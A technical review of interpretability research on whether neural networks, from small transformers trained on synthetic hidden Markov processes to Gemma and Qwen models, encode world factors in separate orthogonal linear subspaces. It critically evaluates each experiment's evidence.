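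They illustrate the cause with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. Suppose someone invents a category "blegg" for the tokens a, b and c. If its vector is the average g = (a + b + c)/3 and the token vectors have length one, then g · a = ⅓ and g · g = ⅓, so g is orthogonal to a − g. The hierarchy relation holds exactly, and it would hold for any other grouping. (The post defines g as the sum rather than the average, for which this relation fails, but the correction supports its conclusion.)

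Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the relation holds only approximately. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a result must clearly beat this random baseline to count as evidence about the model.

The simplices are even less surprising, because k points in a space of many dimensions almost always form a simplex, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. The belief triangles of Shai and colleagues are a more specific prediction, since the theory determines where each context's point should fall inside the triangle, up to a linear transformation.

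Golechha and colleagues also found the vectors for joy and sadness to be nearly orthogonal, and they object that opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker because joy and sadness are both emotions and have much in common, so it isn't obvious what angle a good representation should give them. The tests with nonsense categories and random vectors are a stronger objection, since these contain no learned structure for the method to find. They show that the method would report right angles whether or not real concepts are orthogonal, which leaves open whether they are.

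Values near zero are weak evidence about geometry because of how the causal inner product is defined. A word's score for a concept is the dot product of its token vector with that concept's writing direction. The causal inner product of two concepts, each scaled to length one, equals the correlation between their scores across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues assumed that this correlation is zero for separable concepts, so the near-orthogonality they found supports that assumption but adds no separate fact about geometry. At the final layer, the causal inner product between the gender direction and the difference between the tokens "King" and "king" determines how much steering changes the odds between those tokens, so the steering result is not independent evidence either.

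Values far from zero could be more informative, because unrelated random directions would not form groups. But some of the groups may come from shared words. French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract vectors for French words, so they would be correlated even if every token vector were random. The same applies to hierarchies, since every word for a dog is also a word for a mammal. In their slides on the WordNet results, Park and colleagues compare the cosines between concept vectors with those of shuffled vectors as a control. A control that kept the word lists and randomised only the token vectors would separate the effect of shared words from what the model has learned.

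Yao and colleagues see the dispute as one over which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Researchers still use the causal inner product despite this dispute. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, which is open to the same objection unless the values are compared with chance. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to put token and context vectors into a shared space. This use is safer because the change of coordinates preserves the model's output whether or not the resulting right angles are meaningful.

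Whitening would cause a similar problem for factor subspaces. If an analyst whitens the activations themselves, any factored code with uncorrelated factors becomes exactly orthogonal, whatever its original angles. For example, colour and shape subspaces at 60 degrees to each other would end up at 90 degrees. Overlap measured after whitening shows whether the factors are correlated in the data, but the original angles cannot be recovered from it.

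## Experiments on models trained with known factors

Synthetic data make a network's geometry easier to interpret because researchers know the factors that generate the data and can calculate each factor's predictive vector after every context. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such data and compared the activations with both a factored and a joint code. Ehrlich and colleagues extended the experiments to factors that influence each other, and edited the activations to test whether the networks use them.

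### Five factors in 432 tokens

Shai and colleagues run five processes side by side, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. At each step, a Mess3 process keeps its hidden state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

The Bloch Walk has four symbols, and its predictive vector is a point (a, b) in a disc of radius one. With the settings of the main experiment, the four symbols have the probabilities

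0.25 + 0.15b, 0.25 − 0.15b, 0.25 + 0.15a and 0.25 − 0.15a.

The point starts at the centre, where all four symbols are equally likely. If the first symbol comes up, the point moves to (0, 0.6), which raises that symbol's probability to 0.34 and lowers the second symbol's to 0.16. If the same symbol comes up again, the point moves to (0, 0.88); if the third symbol comes up instead, it moves to (0.6, −0.48).

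The five symbols of each step form a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, numbered from 0 to 431. For example, the symbols 2, 1, 0, 3 and 1 become token 194, and changing the first symbol from 2 to 1 gives token 193. The network receives both tokens as arbitrary labels, so it can learn that they share four of their five symbols only from the way tokens follow one another.

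The main model is a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream. It learns to predict the next token in eight-token sequences. Most measurements use the activations after the last layer, before the final normalisation.

### Dimensions and angles after training

A linear regression from these activations recovers the predictive vectors of all five factors, and its error falls with the loss during training. Because the predictive vectors spread over their triangles and discs, a linear copy of them is a dense code. The regression does not show whether the code is factored, because it would also work on a joint code.

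A factored code would need 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the activations, while a joint code would need 135 of its 242. With random weights, the activations need about 100. Early in training, the number falls below what the factored code requires, and it later settles at 11.

This is a weaker test than it appears in the main model, because the joint code needs 135 dimensions and the model has only 120. It could not have stored the full joint code even if training favored it. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained models with 480 dimensions, enough for the whole joint code, and these models also learned the factored form. Using sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference either.

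Shai and colleagues use a procedure they call vary-one analysis to find the directions that belong to one factor. They fix the symbols of four factors for the whole sequence and let the fifth vary. They then subtract the average activation, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors. They repeat this for many settings of the fixed factors, pool the results, and run PCA. The first few components span the candidate subspace for the factor that varied.

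Pooling makes this a direct test of factoring. In a factored code, the pooled data for a single factor fill two dimensions. In a joint code, a change in one factor moves the activation in a direction that depends on the beliefs about the other four, so the pooled data could spread over 2 × 81 = 162 dimensions if the network had that many.

The trained network comes close to the factored prediction. The dimensions of the five factors add up to 14, and their union has 12. Each Bloch Walk factor needs about four components to reach 95%, which would explain the total of 14 if each Mess3 factor needs two. The extra components may include information about the current token. Telling apart the four symbols of a Bloch Walk process can take three dimensions, one more than its predictive vector needs.

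The measured overlaps between subspaces are better evidence of orthogonality than sums of dimensions, which can't establish right angles. At the start of training, the candidate subspaces overlap substantially. During training, the overlap drops markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each factor. Those components hold the relevant information. When Shai and colleagues keep only them, a regression still recovers most of each factor's geometry. The planes that hold the predictive vectors are therefore close to orthogonal, while the weaker components beyond them are not. Shai and colleagues describe the result as approximate rather than exact orthogonality.

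The factors are already separated in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The trained embedding matrix has about 12 non-negligible singular values, which is the number needed to identify each factor's symbol separately (two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process). Successive principal components of the embeddings each sort the tokens by one factor's symbol. Embeddings with random weights lack this pattern. A factored embedding makes sense for this task regardless of what later layers do, because each factor's update depends only on its own symbol.

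### Dependent factors and recurrent networks

In a second experiment, the factors form a chain of the kind described earlier, which a factored code can still represent without loss. The first Mess3 factor runs as before, and each factor's symbol selects which version of the process the next factor runs at that step. The second and third Mess3 factors have three versions each, and the two Bloch Walk factors have three and four.

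In the version of Mess3 used so far, a symbol becomes more likely as the probability of its matching state rises. In another version, the process always leaves its current state, and a symbol becomes less likely as the probability of its matching state rises, because the symbol's probability is 0.40 minus 0.20 times the matching state's probability.

The transformer again learned linear copies of all five predictive vectors, and its effective dimension fell to 10. This shows that the factored code does not depend on the factors being independent. The experiment gives less evidence about angles, because vary-one analysis does not work on a chain, and Shai and colleagues report only regression fits and dimension counts for the chain.

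Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a state forward, gave a similar but less sharp result. A plain recurrent network needed about 10 components to reach 95% of the variance with 32 dimensions, and about 16 with 64. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, already used more components at 32 dimensions. The joint code does not fit in 32 or 64 dimensions. It does fit in 256, but the variance curve of a recurrent network that size was still much closer to the factored prediction. All of these networks had linear maps to the five factors. Whatever favours factored codes is therefore not specific to attention, although the transformers matched the predicted dimension most closely.

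### Additive log-probabilities

The following explanation is an inference from the set-up and not one that Shai and colleagues discuss. It concerns the output of the network rather than its beliefs. If the factors are independent, the probability of a token x is the product of the probabilities of its symbols z₁, …, z₅, so the logarithms add:

log P(x) = log P₁(z₁) + log P₂(z₂) + … + log P₅(z₅).

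A transformer produces logits, one number per token, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. The softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. The ideal logits are therefore the log-probabilities plus any constant shared by all tokens.

Once constants drop out, a term that depends only on a three-symbol factor varies in at most two dimensions, and one that depends only on a four-symbol factor varies in at most three. The logits for all 432 tokens therefore need at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions. The last layer could produce these logits as a sum of five separate terms, even if the earlier layers had computed a joint belief.

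The right angles may come from the same source. Among the 432 tokens, each symbol of one factor occurs equally often with each symbol of any other factor. If each term is centred to average zero over its factor's symbols, the dot product between the terms of two factors is zero. The ideal logits thus lie in orthogonal subspaces, one per factor. The activations' subspaces would also be roughly orthogonal if the matrix that converts activations into logits roughly preserved angles.

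A measured dimension of 11 can't distinguish this explanation from a code for beliefs. In the main experiment, Mess3 symbols have probabilities between 0.28 and 0.44, where the logarithm is nearly linear, so the triangle of log-probabilities is a slightly bent copy of the belief triangle and a linear regression would fit it well. The Bloch Walk's log-probabilities use a third dimension only weakly. In perpendicular coordinates, two coordinates reach 0.98 at the edge of the disc, while the third stays within 0.22 of zero. Counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance could easily miss the third.

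Shai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their processes, each factor's predictive vector corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next symbol, so their experiments test how a network arranges this information but not whether it keeps information beyond what it needs to predict the next symbol.

The results from the dependent chain partly address the objection. The probability of a factor's symbol also depends on the previous factor's symbol, so five separate lists of symbol scores are not enough. The logits may need up to 23 more dimensions for pairs of neighbouring symbols (2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3). This raises the limit from 12 to 35, but the measured dimension was still 10.

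However, the log-probability of a token in the chain is still a sum of five terms, each of which depends only on the belief about one factor. When the logarithm is approximately linear, each term varies mainly along two directions, so most of the variance could again fit into about ten dimensions. Although the chain rules out a network that merely scores each symbol separately, the additive code could still result from the form of the output rather than from a tendency to represent the world in parts.

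Evidence from other models suggests that transformers can represent more than next-token log-probabilities. Balcells and colleagues prompted the language model Qwen3.5-9B with sequences from several hidden Markov models. For every process except Mess3, the model's activations predicted the belief states better than the exact next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. Mess3 supplies three of the five factors in the main experiment. Each sequence also came from a single process, so the results do not show how a network would combine several.

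### Noise and the claim of a bias toward factoring

Shai and colleagues again used five independent factors to test the third prediction of the Factored World Hypothesis, that transformers favour a factored code even when it loses information. They passed each token through the noisy channel described earlier, which replaces it with a random token with probability ε, and trained models at eight noise levels, from none to 50% of tokens randomised.

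At every noise level, the effective dimension first fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, the final distribution of variance was only slightly different from the one without noise. With 10% or more, the networks spread their variance over more and more dimensions during training. Even at the highest noise levels, the final distribution resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that the factored code is an attractor that networks reach quickly and leave only under sustained pressure from the loss.

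The later expansion shows that the networks could reduce their loss by using more dimensions, and its slow start is the evidence for a bias. However, representations also collapse early and then expand in language models whose data have no designed factors, which complicates this evidence. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports this sequence in OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The effective rank drops rapidly, then grows substantially, and in a third phase the variance concentrates again in fewer directions.

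Several other measurements agree. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the average cosine similarity between last-layer activations in four Pythia models rises from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. The paper also finds representation collapse in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a dimension measure for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters falls sharply, recovers and falls again late in training.

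The initial weights also affect how much representations collapse during training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares networks trained on time series from either random weights or a language model's weights. Those that started from random weights collapsed in nearly all layers and then expanded. Those that started from a language model's weights were already compressed, and their effective rank on time series fell only moderately. The collapse may therefore be an early stage of training from random weights, whatever the data contain.

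*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a four-layer transformer trained on tasks such as addition and sorting, the dimension of the representations fell furthest and recovered most slowly in the deeper layers. In the last layer, it stayed low even after the network had learned the task. A low dimension is therefore least surprising at the last layer, where Shai and colleagues took most of their measurements.

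A general collapse alone doesn't explain why the number of dimensions should settle near 10. But Shai and colleagues used five factors and a factored dimension of 10 in all these runs, so the experiments can't show whether the depth of the collapse depends on the number of factors. In the run without noise, the activations fell below 10 dimensions and then rose. A network that goes from fewer than 10 dimensions to many more will pass through 10 with or without a bias toward factoring. At low noise, the number of dimensions moved away from 10 slowly, but an unbiased learner would do the same, because a factored code loses little when noise is low.

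A network learning a joint code might also look factored at first because of differences in variance, though this is again an inference. With two factors, the joint vector is the sum of a constant, a change for the first factor, a change for the second, and the product of the two changes. The product terms are small when beliefs are uncertain. For two Mess3 factors after one token, each single-factor direction has 6.25 times the variance of each product direction. If training learns the highest-variance directions first, the separate beliefs will appear before the correlations between them.

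The same holds for the logits. With noise, the probability of a token is roughly

(1 − ε) P₁(z₁) P₂(z₂) ⋯ P₅(z₅) + ε/432,

and the logarithm of this sum no longer splits into separate terms. Yet if the factors' predictions are close to uniform, a sum of separate terms is a good first approximation. Learning that part first and correcting it later would produce the observed collapse and expansion.

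These accounts suggest that networks learn the factored part of a prediction first because it is the largest and simplest part. That would still be a bias, but a weaker one than a preference for factored codes themselves. To support the stronger reading, an experiment would have to show that the early activations in noisy runs already divide into one orthogonal subspace per factor. The evidence reported for those runs shows only how variance is distributed over components. It would also help to vary the number of factors and compare each network's loss with the lowest loss a factored code allows.

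Published versions of the abstract differ in how strongly they state the claim. In the February 2026 preprint, Shai and colleagues write that networks continue to favour factored codes early in training, "reflecting an inductive bias toward factoring at the cost of fidelity". On one page for the paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the abstract omits this interpretation. It describes only the observation that when noise or dependencies break the structure, models "gradually expand their effective dimensionality over training to recover fidelity". A second ICML page keeps the original abstract, so the change is not a clear withdrawal of the claim.

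### Interacting agents

Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers of the same size on pairs of agents that respond to each other's actions. Each token consists of both agents' actions. In the main example, one agent runs versions of Mess3 and the other runs versions of a process with two hidden states. By the end of training, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences.

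Such scores should be compared with those from an untrained network, because a random network already preserves much of its input. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the roles of the two agents, the probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the network was trained. Training then reduced the error for the true beliefs by a factor of 40 to 280, while the fit to shuffled beliefs stayed near zero throughout.

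A second series of experiments varies the number of agents, which Shai and colleagues did not do. Two to five agents pass messages around a ring. With N agents, the joint code has 9^N − 1 dimensions and the factored code has 8N. For three or more agents, the number of components needed to explain 80% or 95% of the variance in the activations matched the number for factored beliefs to within one. For three, four and five agents, joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components at 95%, which is 2.5 to 11 times as many. Changing the width of the residual stream from 60 to 240 dimensions made little difference. This is stronger evidence for factoring than a single count of 11, because the measured dimension follows the prediction as the number of factors changes.

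To test whether the networks use these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. They first fitted the activations as a sum of one linear term per factor,

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about the two agents. The columns of E₁ and E₂ are writing directions in the sense of the previous section. To change the first belief from b₁ to b₁′, they add E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the last layer's activation and let the network finish its prediction.

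The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the exact prediction for the altered pair of beliefs. Partial edits gave predictions that followed the exact answers for intermediate beliefs. The network therefore responds continuously to position in the subspace, not just to a set of familiar points.

Ehrlich and colleagues found that the choice of writing directions mattered. Editing along directions derived from the probes worked less well, and they suggest that probes sometimes pick up weak directions that mirror the belief but have little effect on the output. The reading and writing subspaces of the same factor had a mean overlap of only 0.05. This raises a concern about the method that Shai and colleagues propose for dependent factors, because a subspace spanned by regression weights may be almost unrelated to the one in which the activation moves when the factor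 changes.

These networks had factored codes, but the writing subspaces of different agents were not orthogonal. Between 13% and 58% of one factor's subspace lay inside those of the others. In a 120-dimensional space, only 2.5% of a random two-dimensional subspace would lie inside a random three-dimensional one. If the activations varied in just the five dimensions that such a pair needs, the chance level would be 60%, so the measured overlap may still be lower than chance in the space the network uses.

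Because of the overlap, an edit to one belief also disturbs the directions in which the network stores the others. Ehrlich and colleagues tried a variant without the part of the edit that causes this disturbance, which made up 23% to 66% of the edit. In the set-ups where the ordinary edit worked well, it closed 96.5% to 99.6% of the gap, and the variant closed 89.5% to 99.6%. The edits therefore don't need to disturb the other factors to succeed, and an editor can still steer one factor at a time when the overlap is moderate.

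Steering failed for one kind of process. Two of the set-ups paired Mess3 with the two-state source from the earlier worked example. In one arrangement, the edits closed 74% of the gap for Mess3 and 90% for the two-state source. With the roles swapped, the figures were 69% for the source and −41% for Mess3, meaning the edits moved the Mess3 prediction away from its target. Removing the overlapping part raised the Mess3 figure to 14%. The cause is unknown, but overlap between the subspaces does not explain it, since other set-ups with similar overlap could be steered.

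These results don't rule out the explanation from additive logits. When both agents' actions are visible, the probability of a token is a product of one term per agent, so the log-probabilities also add. The edits act on the last layer, right before the network forms its logits. They show that the output depends on the edited directions, but they provide little evidence about how earlier layers update the beliefs.

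The experiments with hidden actions are more informative on this point. Ehrlich and colleagues built pairs of agents with five hidden states and three actions each, and trained separate networks on both agents' actions, on the first agent's alone and on the second's alone. As noted earlier, hiding one agent's actions entangles the exact beliefs and raises their dimension. They repeated the comparison for five random pairs of agents and counted the components that reach 95% of the variance:

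| Visible actions | Exact beliefs | Trained networks, mean | Trained networks, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 8 | 16 | 10–21 |
| One agent | 18–22 | 28 | 12–42 |
| The other agent | 18–22 | 27 | 23–34 |

All fifteen networks predicted almost as well as possible. In each of the ten comparisons within a pair of agents, the network that saw less used 2 to 21 more dimensions.

A network given one agent's actions predicts one of three tokens, so its logits vary in at most two dimensions, but its activations used about 27. Information about the current token can't explain this either, since the networks whose activations used more dimensions had fewer tokens to distinguish. The last layer's activations evidently hold information about later tokens as well, and the logits don't limit their dimension. This weakens the additive explanation because it shows that a network will keep a larger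 code when the data require one.

Ehrlich and colleagues state three limits of this evidence. The difference disappears at 80% of the variance, where all three groups average about six components. One of the ten differences is only two components. In every group, the networks also use more dimensions than the exact beliefs do, so the count includes other information and only roughly measures the code for beliefs.

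### Factors that are always present

None of these experiments tests factored codes against superposition. In the experiment by Shai and colleagues, all five factors affect every token and the network has plenty of dimensions, so sharing dimensions between factors would have no benefit.

The variations have the same limit. No network had to represent more factors than its dimensions could separate, and no factor was absent from most contexts. Shai and colleagues' transformers had 48 to 480 dimensions, while the factored code uses 10. Ehrlich and colleagues' largest telephone network had 120 dimensions, while its factored code uses 40.

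Ehrlich and colleagues also point out that PCA cannot count features in superposition. If a network stored 1,000 rare features in 100 shared dimensions, PCA would find at most 100 dimensions. A low effective dimension is good evidence against a joint code, in which the factors' dimensions multiply. But it cannot show whether many rarely active factors share the same few directions, and text may contain such factors.

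## Evidence from language models trained on text

Nobody has a list of the factors that generate text, so researchers can't compare a language model's activations with the correct predictive vector for each factor. The case for factored codes in these models rests on a general argument about size and on indirect experiments.

### The argument that large models must factor

Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that their results extend to larger models, because of the pressure to save dimensions described earlier. The full argument has four premises:

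1. Text comes from many parts that are roughly conditionally independent.
2. Models store predictive vectors linearly.
3. A joint code for all the parts would not fit in the residual stream.
4. When a joint code does not fit, training finds the factored sum.

The premise about independent parts is doubtful because a word or punctuation mark often has more than one possible cause. Suppose a text may be informal and its narrator may be excited, each with probability ½ and independently of the other. An exclamation mark is equally likely whether one or both are true, and impossible if neither is. After an exclamation mark, three combinations remain, each with probability ⅓. A factored code represents only the separate probabilities, which are ⅔ for "informal" and ⅔ for "excited". Multiplying them gives a probability of 4/9 that both are true instead of the correct ⅓, and the code loses 0.25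 bits as a result.

Exact independence may not be necessary, since the networks in Shai and colleagues' work stayed close to the factored code when noise was weak. A language model might also have a factored code for most parts of a text, with extra dimensions for the strongest correlations.

### Linear beliefs in language models

Much of the evidence for linear storage comes from prompts made of synthetic data. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Probes fitted to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states at the other 4,000 with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, depending on the language model and the process.

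Part of this score reflects a general memory of recent letters. Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the previous one. They calculated the beliefs the full HMM would assign after the last few letters of these sequences, and probes recovered those beliefs surprisingly well in three of the four main examples. For most processes, activations from the true sequences fit better once the calculation included enough letters.

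The models also use this information. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief component of the activations at the last ten positions with a different belief. After replacements in the last third of the layers, the prediction matched the new belief about as well as the unmodified prediction matched the true one. It is still unclear whether the belief affects anything beyond the next token. The experiments support linear storage, but they do not test factoring because each prompt involves only one process.

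*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents. Since the steering rule and Gemma's token probabilities are known, one can calculate the correct belief about the active direction after each token.

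A linear probe recovered this belief with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess was right for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Most of this success does not depend on the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 probably comes from learning which directions follow which. The two models scored the same on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring does not help.

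Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only tokens before the first change of direction so that traces of earlier directions could not create a ring. The averages did not form a ring in their first two principal components. A plane fitted to the true ring order explained 38% of their variance, more than a plane fitted to any of the 2,519 other possible orders. The effect is real but small, since eight averages vary in seven dimensions and a plane would explain about two-sevenths of the variance, or 29%, if they had no preferred arrangement.

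This result extends the evidence for linear storage to natural-looking text. It also gives modest evidence of ordered structure within one factor's subspace, which is relevant to whether the code there is dense. The experiment planted only one factor, so it can't test whether factors have separate or orthogonal subspaces. Jerpelea did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses the ring.

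### Limited room and the result of training

A joint code for just eight three-state factors would need more than the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B, so a full joint code for text cannot fit.

But sparse superposition could fit more combinations than dimensions. If a model assigned almost all probability to one state of each factor, only one combination would be active at a time. Twenty three-state factors have about 3.5 billion combinations. About 220 dimensions would be enough to read them under Vompa's condition, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. A better objection to such a code is that the network would have to learn billions of directions, many for combinations that never occur in its training data. The code would also fail when the model spread probability across many combinations, because they would all be active at once.

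A model that lacks room for a factored code with orthogonal subspaces also has alternatives to a joint code. It could use small joint codes for groups of closely linked factors and add the results. It could also let the subspaces of rarely present factors overlap, as in the hybrid structure, or leave out factors that barely improve its predictions.

Training may not find a factored code even when one is available. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn "fractured" and "entangled" representations. A fractured representation splits information that belongs together into separate and partly redundant pieces. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent influence each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis,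 training can produce such representations even when the data factor cleanly. Good performance would not rule them out, because two networks can agree on ordinary data and differ only when someone intervenes on them.

Shai and colleagues present their results as a reason for optimism on this point. Small networks learn factored codes, although the codes in Ehrlich and colleagues' networks were mildly entangled. Neither set of experiments tests for the kind of fracture that could occur in a language model, where a concept might have one subspace in prose and another in computer code. An analyst who sampled only prose would find the first subspace and miss the second.

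### A search for independent subspaces

Shai and colleagues write that finding factor subspaces in large models will require new unsupervised tools. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) introduces one candidate tool, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which divides a model's activation space into orthogonal subspaces without labels.

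The method starts from the observation that many features are mutually exclusive. If the previous word is "the", for example, it cannot be any other word. Huang and Hahn trained the ReLU toy model of superposition in 12 dimensions on two independent groups of 20 features, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The model represented the two groups in orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, with superposition inside each.

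In a space like this, every activation is a sum of at most one feature from each group. Suppose one group has three features in a horizontal plane, and another has two on the vertical axis. All activations lie on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has close neighbours. They spread out when projected onto a vertical plane, which puts neighbours farther apart. The correct division of the space should therefore give short distances between neighbours within each subspace.

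NDM rotates the activations h₁, …, h_N with an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. Each block is a candidate subspace. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ minₘ dist( (Rhₙ)⁽ˢ⁾, (Rhₘ)⁽ˢ⁾ ), with m ≠ n,

where (Rhₙ)⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated activation n in block s. The algorithm begins with small blocks of equal size. At regular intervals it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, divides it by their combined number of dimensions, and merges pairs that exceed a threshold. It stops when no pair does.

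Huang and Hahn also give a heuristic justification that does not require features to be mutually exclusive. Short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy within a block. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent on each other.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose role in the model was known from earlier research, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. For each one, they ran the model on a text and replaced the activations in one block at a time with those from a text that differed in that piece of information. If a single block contains the information, replacing that block should change the output and replacing the others should not. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. It is 0 when all blocks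 have equal effects and close to 1 when one block has nearly all the effect.

NDM averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for a random rotation. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. For the subject's name, however, the SAE clusters scored 0.74 and NDM scored 0.50 before adjustment for block size and variance. Different blocks also seemed to have different meanings. For the word "a" in one text, separate blocks at the same layer encoded the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic.

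In larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict what the model has learned, for example by claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the prompt's claim about 60% of the time. When they replaced the activations in one 256-dimensional block with those from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored answer, the model repeated the claim every time. Replacing the same block's activations with those from a prompt designed to prevent copying had no effect. A different block with 64 dimensions affected only copying. They found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B but caution that the detailed mechanisms in these models are unknown.

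These results support the claim that language models keep some kinds of information in separate parts of the space. They show that an orthogonal division is useful, but not that the model's own subspaces are orthogonal, because NDM can only return orthogonal blocks. The replacement test doesn't show this either, because concepts can pass it when their directions are not orthogonal. Suppose NDM is applied to the earlier code, with colour and shape directions at 60 degrees, and splits the plane into the colour direction and the direction perpendicular to it. The first block contains c + s/2, where c is colour and s is shape, and the second contains (√3/2)s. If later layers read both concepts exactly, a change of colour acts only through the first block, and the model's reading of shape depends only on the second. Both concepts would appear perfectly concentrated despite the 60-degree angle.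 Huang and Hahn list the assumption of strong orthogonality among the possible reasons why some small subspaces had no clear meaning.

NDM's blocks also differ slightly from the factors in the theory. NDM merges blocks that are dependent across contexts. Factors in a chain can have correlated beliefs across contexts and still permit a lossless factored code, so NDM might merge them. The blocks are also large, since the search started from at least 32 dimensions per block, enough for 16 three-state factors. NDM does not test density, because its objective can favour a block whether the points in it lie on a few lines or fill a region.

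In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of Llama-2-7b to find subspaces in the model. Earlier work had identified some attention heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues summed the weight matrices of the top 80 heads of each kind to make a "concept lens" and a "token lens", and applied these to activations before doing arithmetic with words. With the concept lens, Athens − Greece + China was closest to Beijing, and accuracy on such analogies was 80%, compared with 47% for the raw activations. The token lens worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

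The arithmetic tests whether the activation is factored. If the activation is the sum of one term for the country and another for whether the word names the country or its capital, then Athens − Greece + China equals Beijing. The test is lenient, because the result only has to be closer to Beijing than to the other words in the task.

Shai and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues when they argue that orthogonal subspaces allow precise interventions, but Feucht and colleagues do not report the angle between the concept and token subspaces. Both lenses use all 4,096 dimensions to some extent, though the strongest 256 directions are enough for the arithmetic. Even two random subspaces of that size would overlap by only 0.06. Either lens can turn a singular noun into a plural, so the two kinds of head have access to some of the same information.

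### Belief triangles in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and tetrahedra like those of belief states. Levinson took the 16,384 latents of an SAE for that layer and used an algorithm to group latents whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. For each group, Levinson rebuilt the group's contribution to the activations and trained a network called AANet on it. AANet looks for a set of corners and describes each point as a weighted average of them. In a belief triangle, these weights, called barycentric coordinates, would be the probabilities of the hidden states.

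Levinson first validated the pipeline on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes, combined into 432 tokens as in Shai and colleagues' experiments. Each process matched a different group of latents, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89 (mean 0.61). These figures are for the best settings, which Levinson presumably chose using the known beliefs. Those beliefs are not available for real text.

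Levinson also reports that this small network encodes several processes along shared directions, which seems to conflict with the orthogonal planes that Shai and colleagues found. The evidence is a set of plots of a few principal components, in which the symbols of two or three processes separate simultaneously. Such plots can't establish that the processes share directions, because PCA may mix two orthogonal planes if they have similar variance.

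In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 latents. Eleven had three corners and two had four. For comparison, Levinson also assigned latents to groups at random, and three of these groups passed the same geometric screening.

A triangle can appear even if the model has no belief over three states, because several latents may tile a subspace, with each carrying all the useful information in its region. To check for this, Levinson's barycentric test takes the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most and predicts each log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, then from each latent separately. A group of latents passes if the coordinates usually predict better than the best single latent.

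Five of the 13 groups passed on points near the corners or in the interior, and two of these passed on both. In one of those two, a group of 26 latents, the coordinates did better than the best latent for all 50 tokens, with a mean R² near the corners of 0.61 against 0.54. The paper is inconsistent about the null groups. According to the caption of its main results table, one of them passed on interior points, but the table and the text show that none did. Two tables also give different scores for two null groups.

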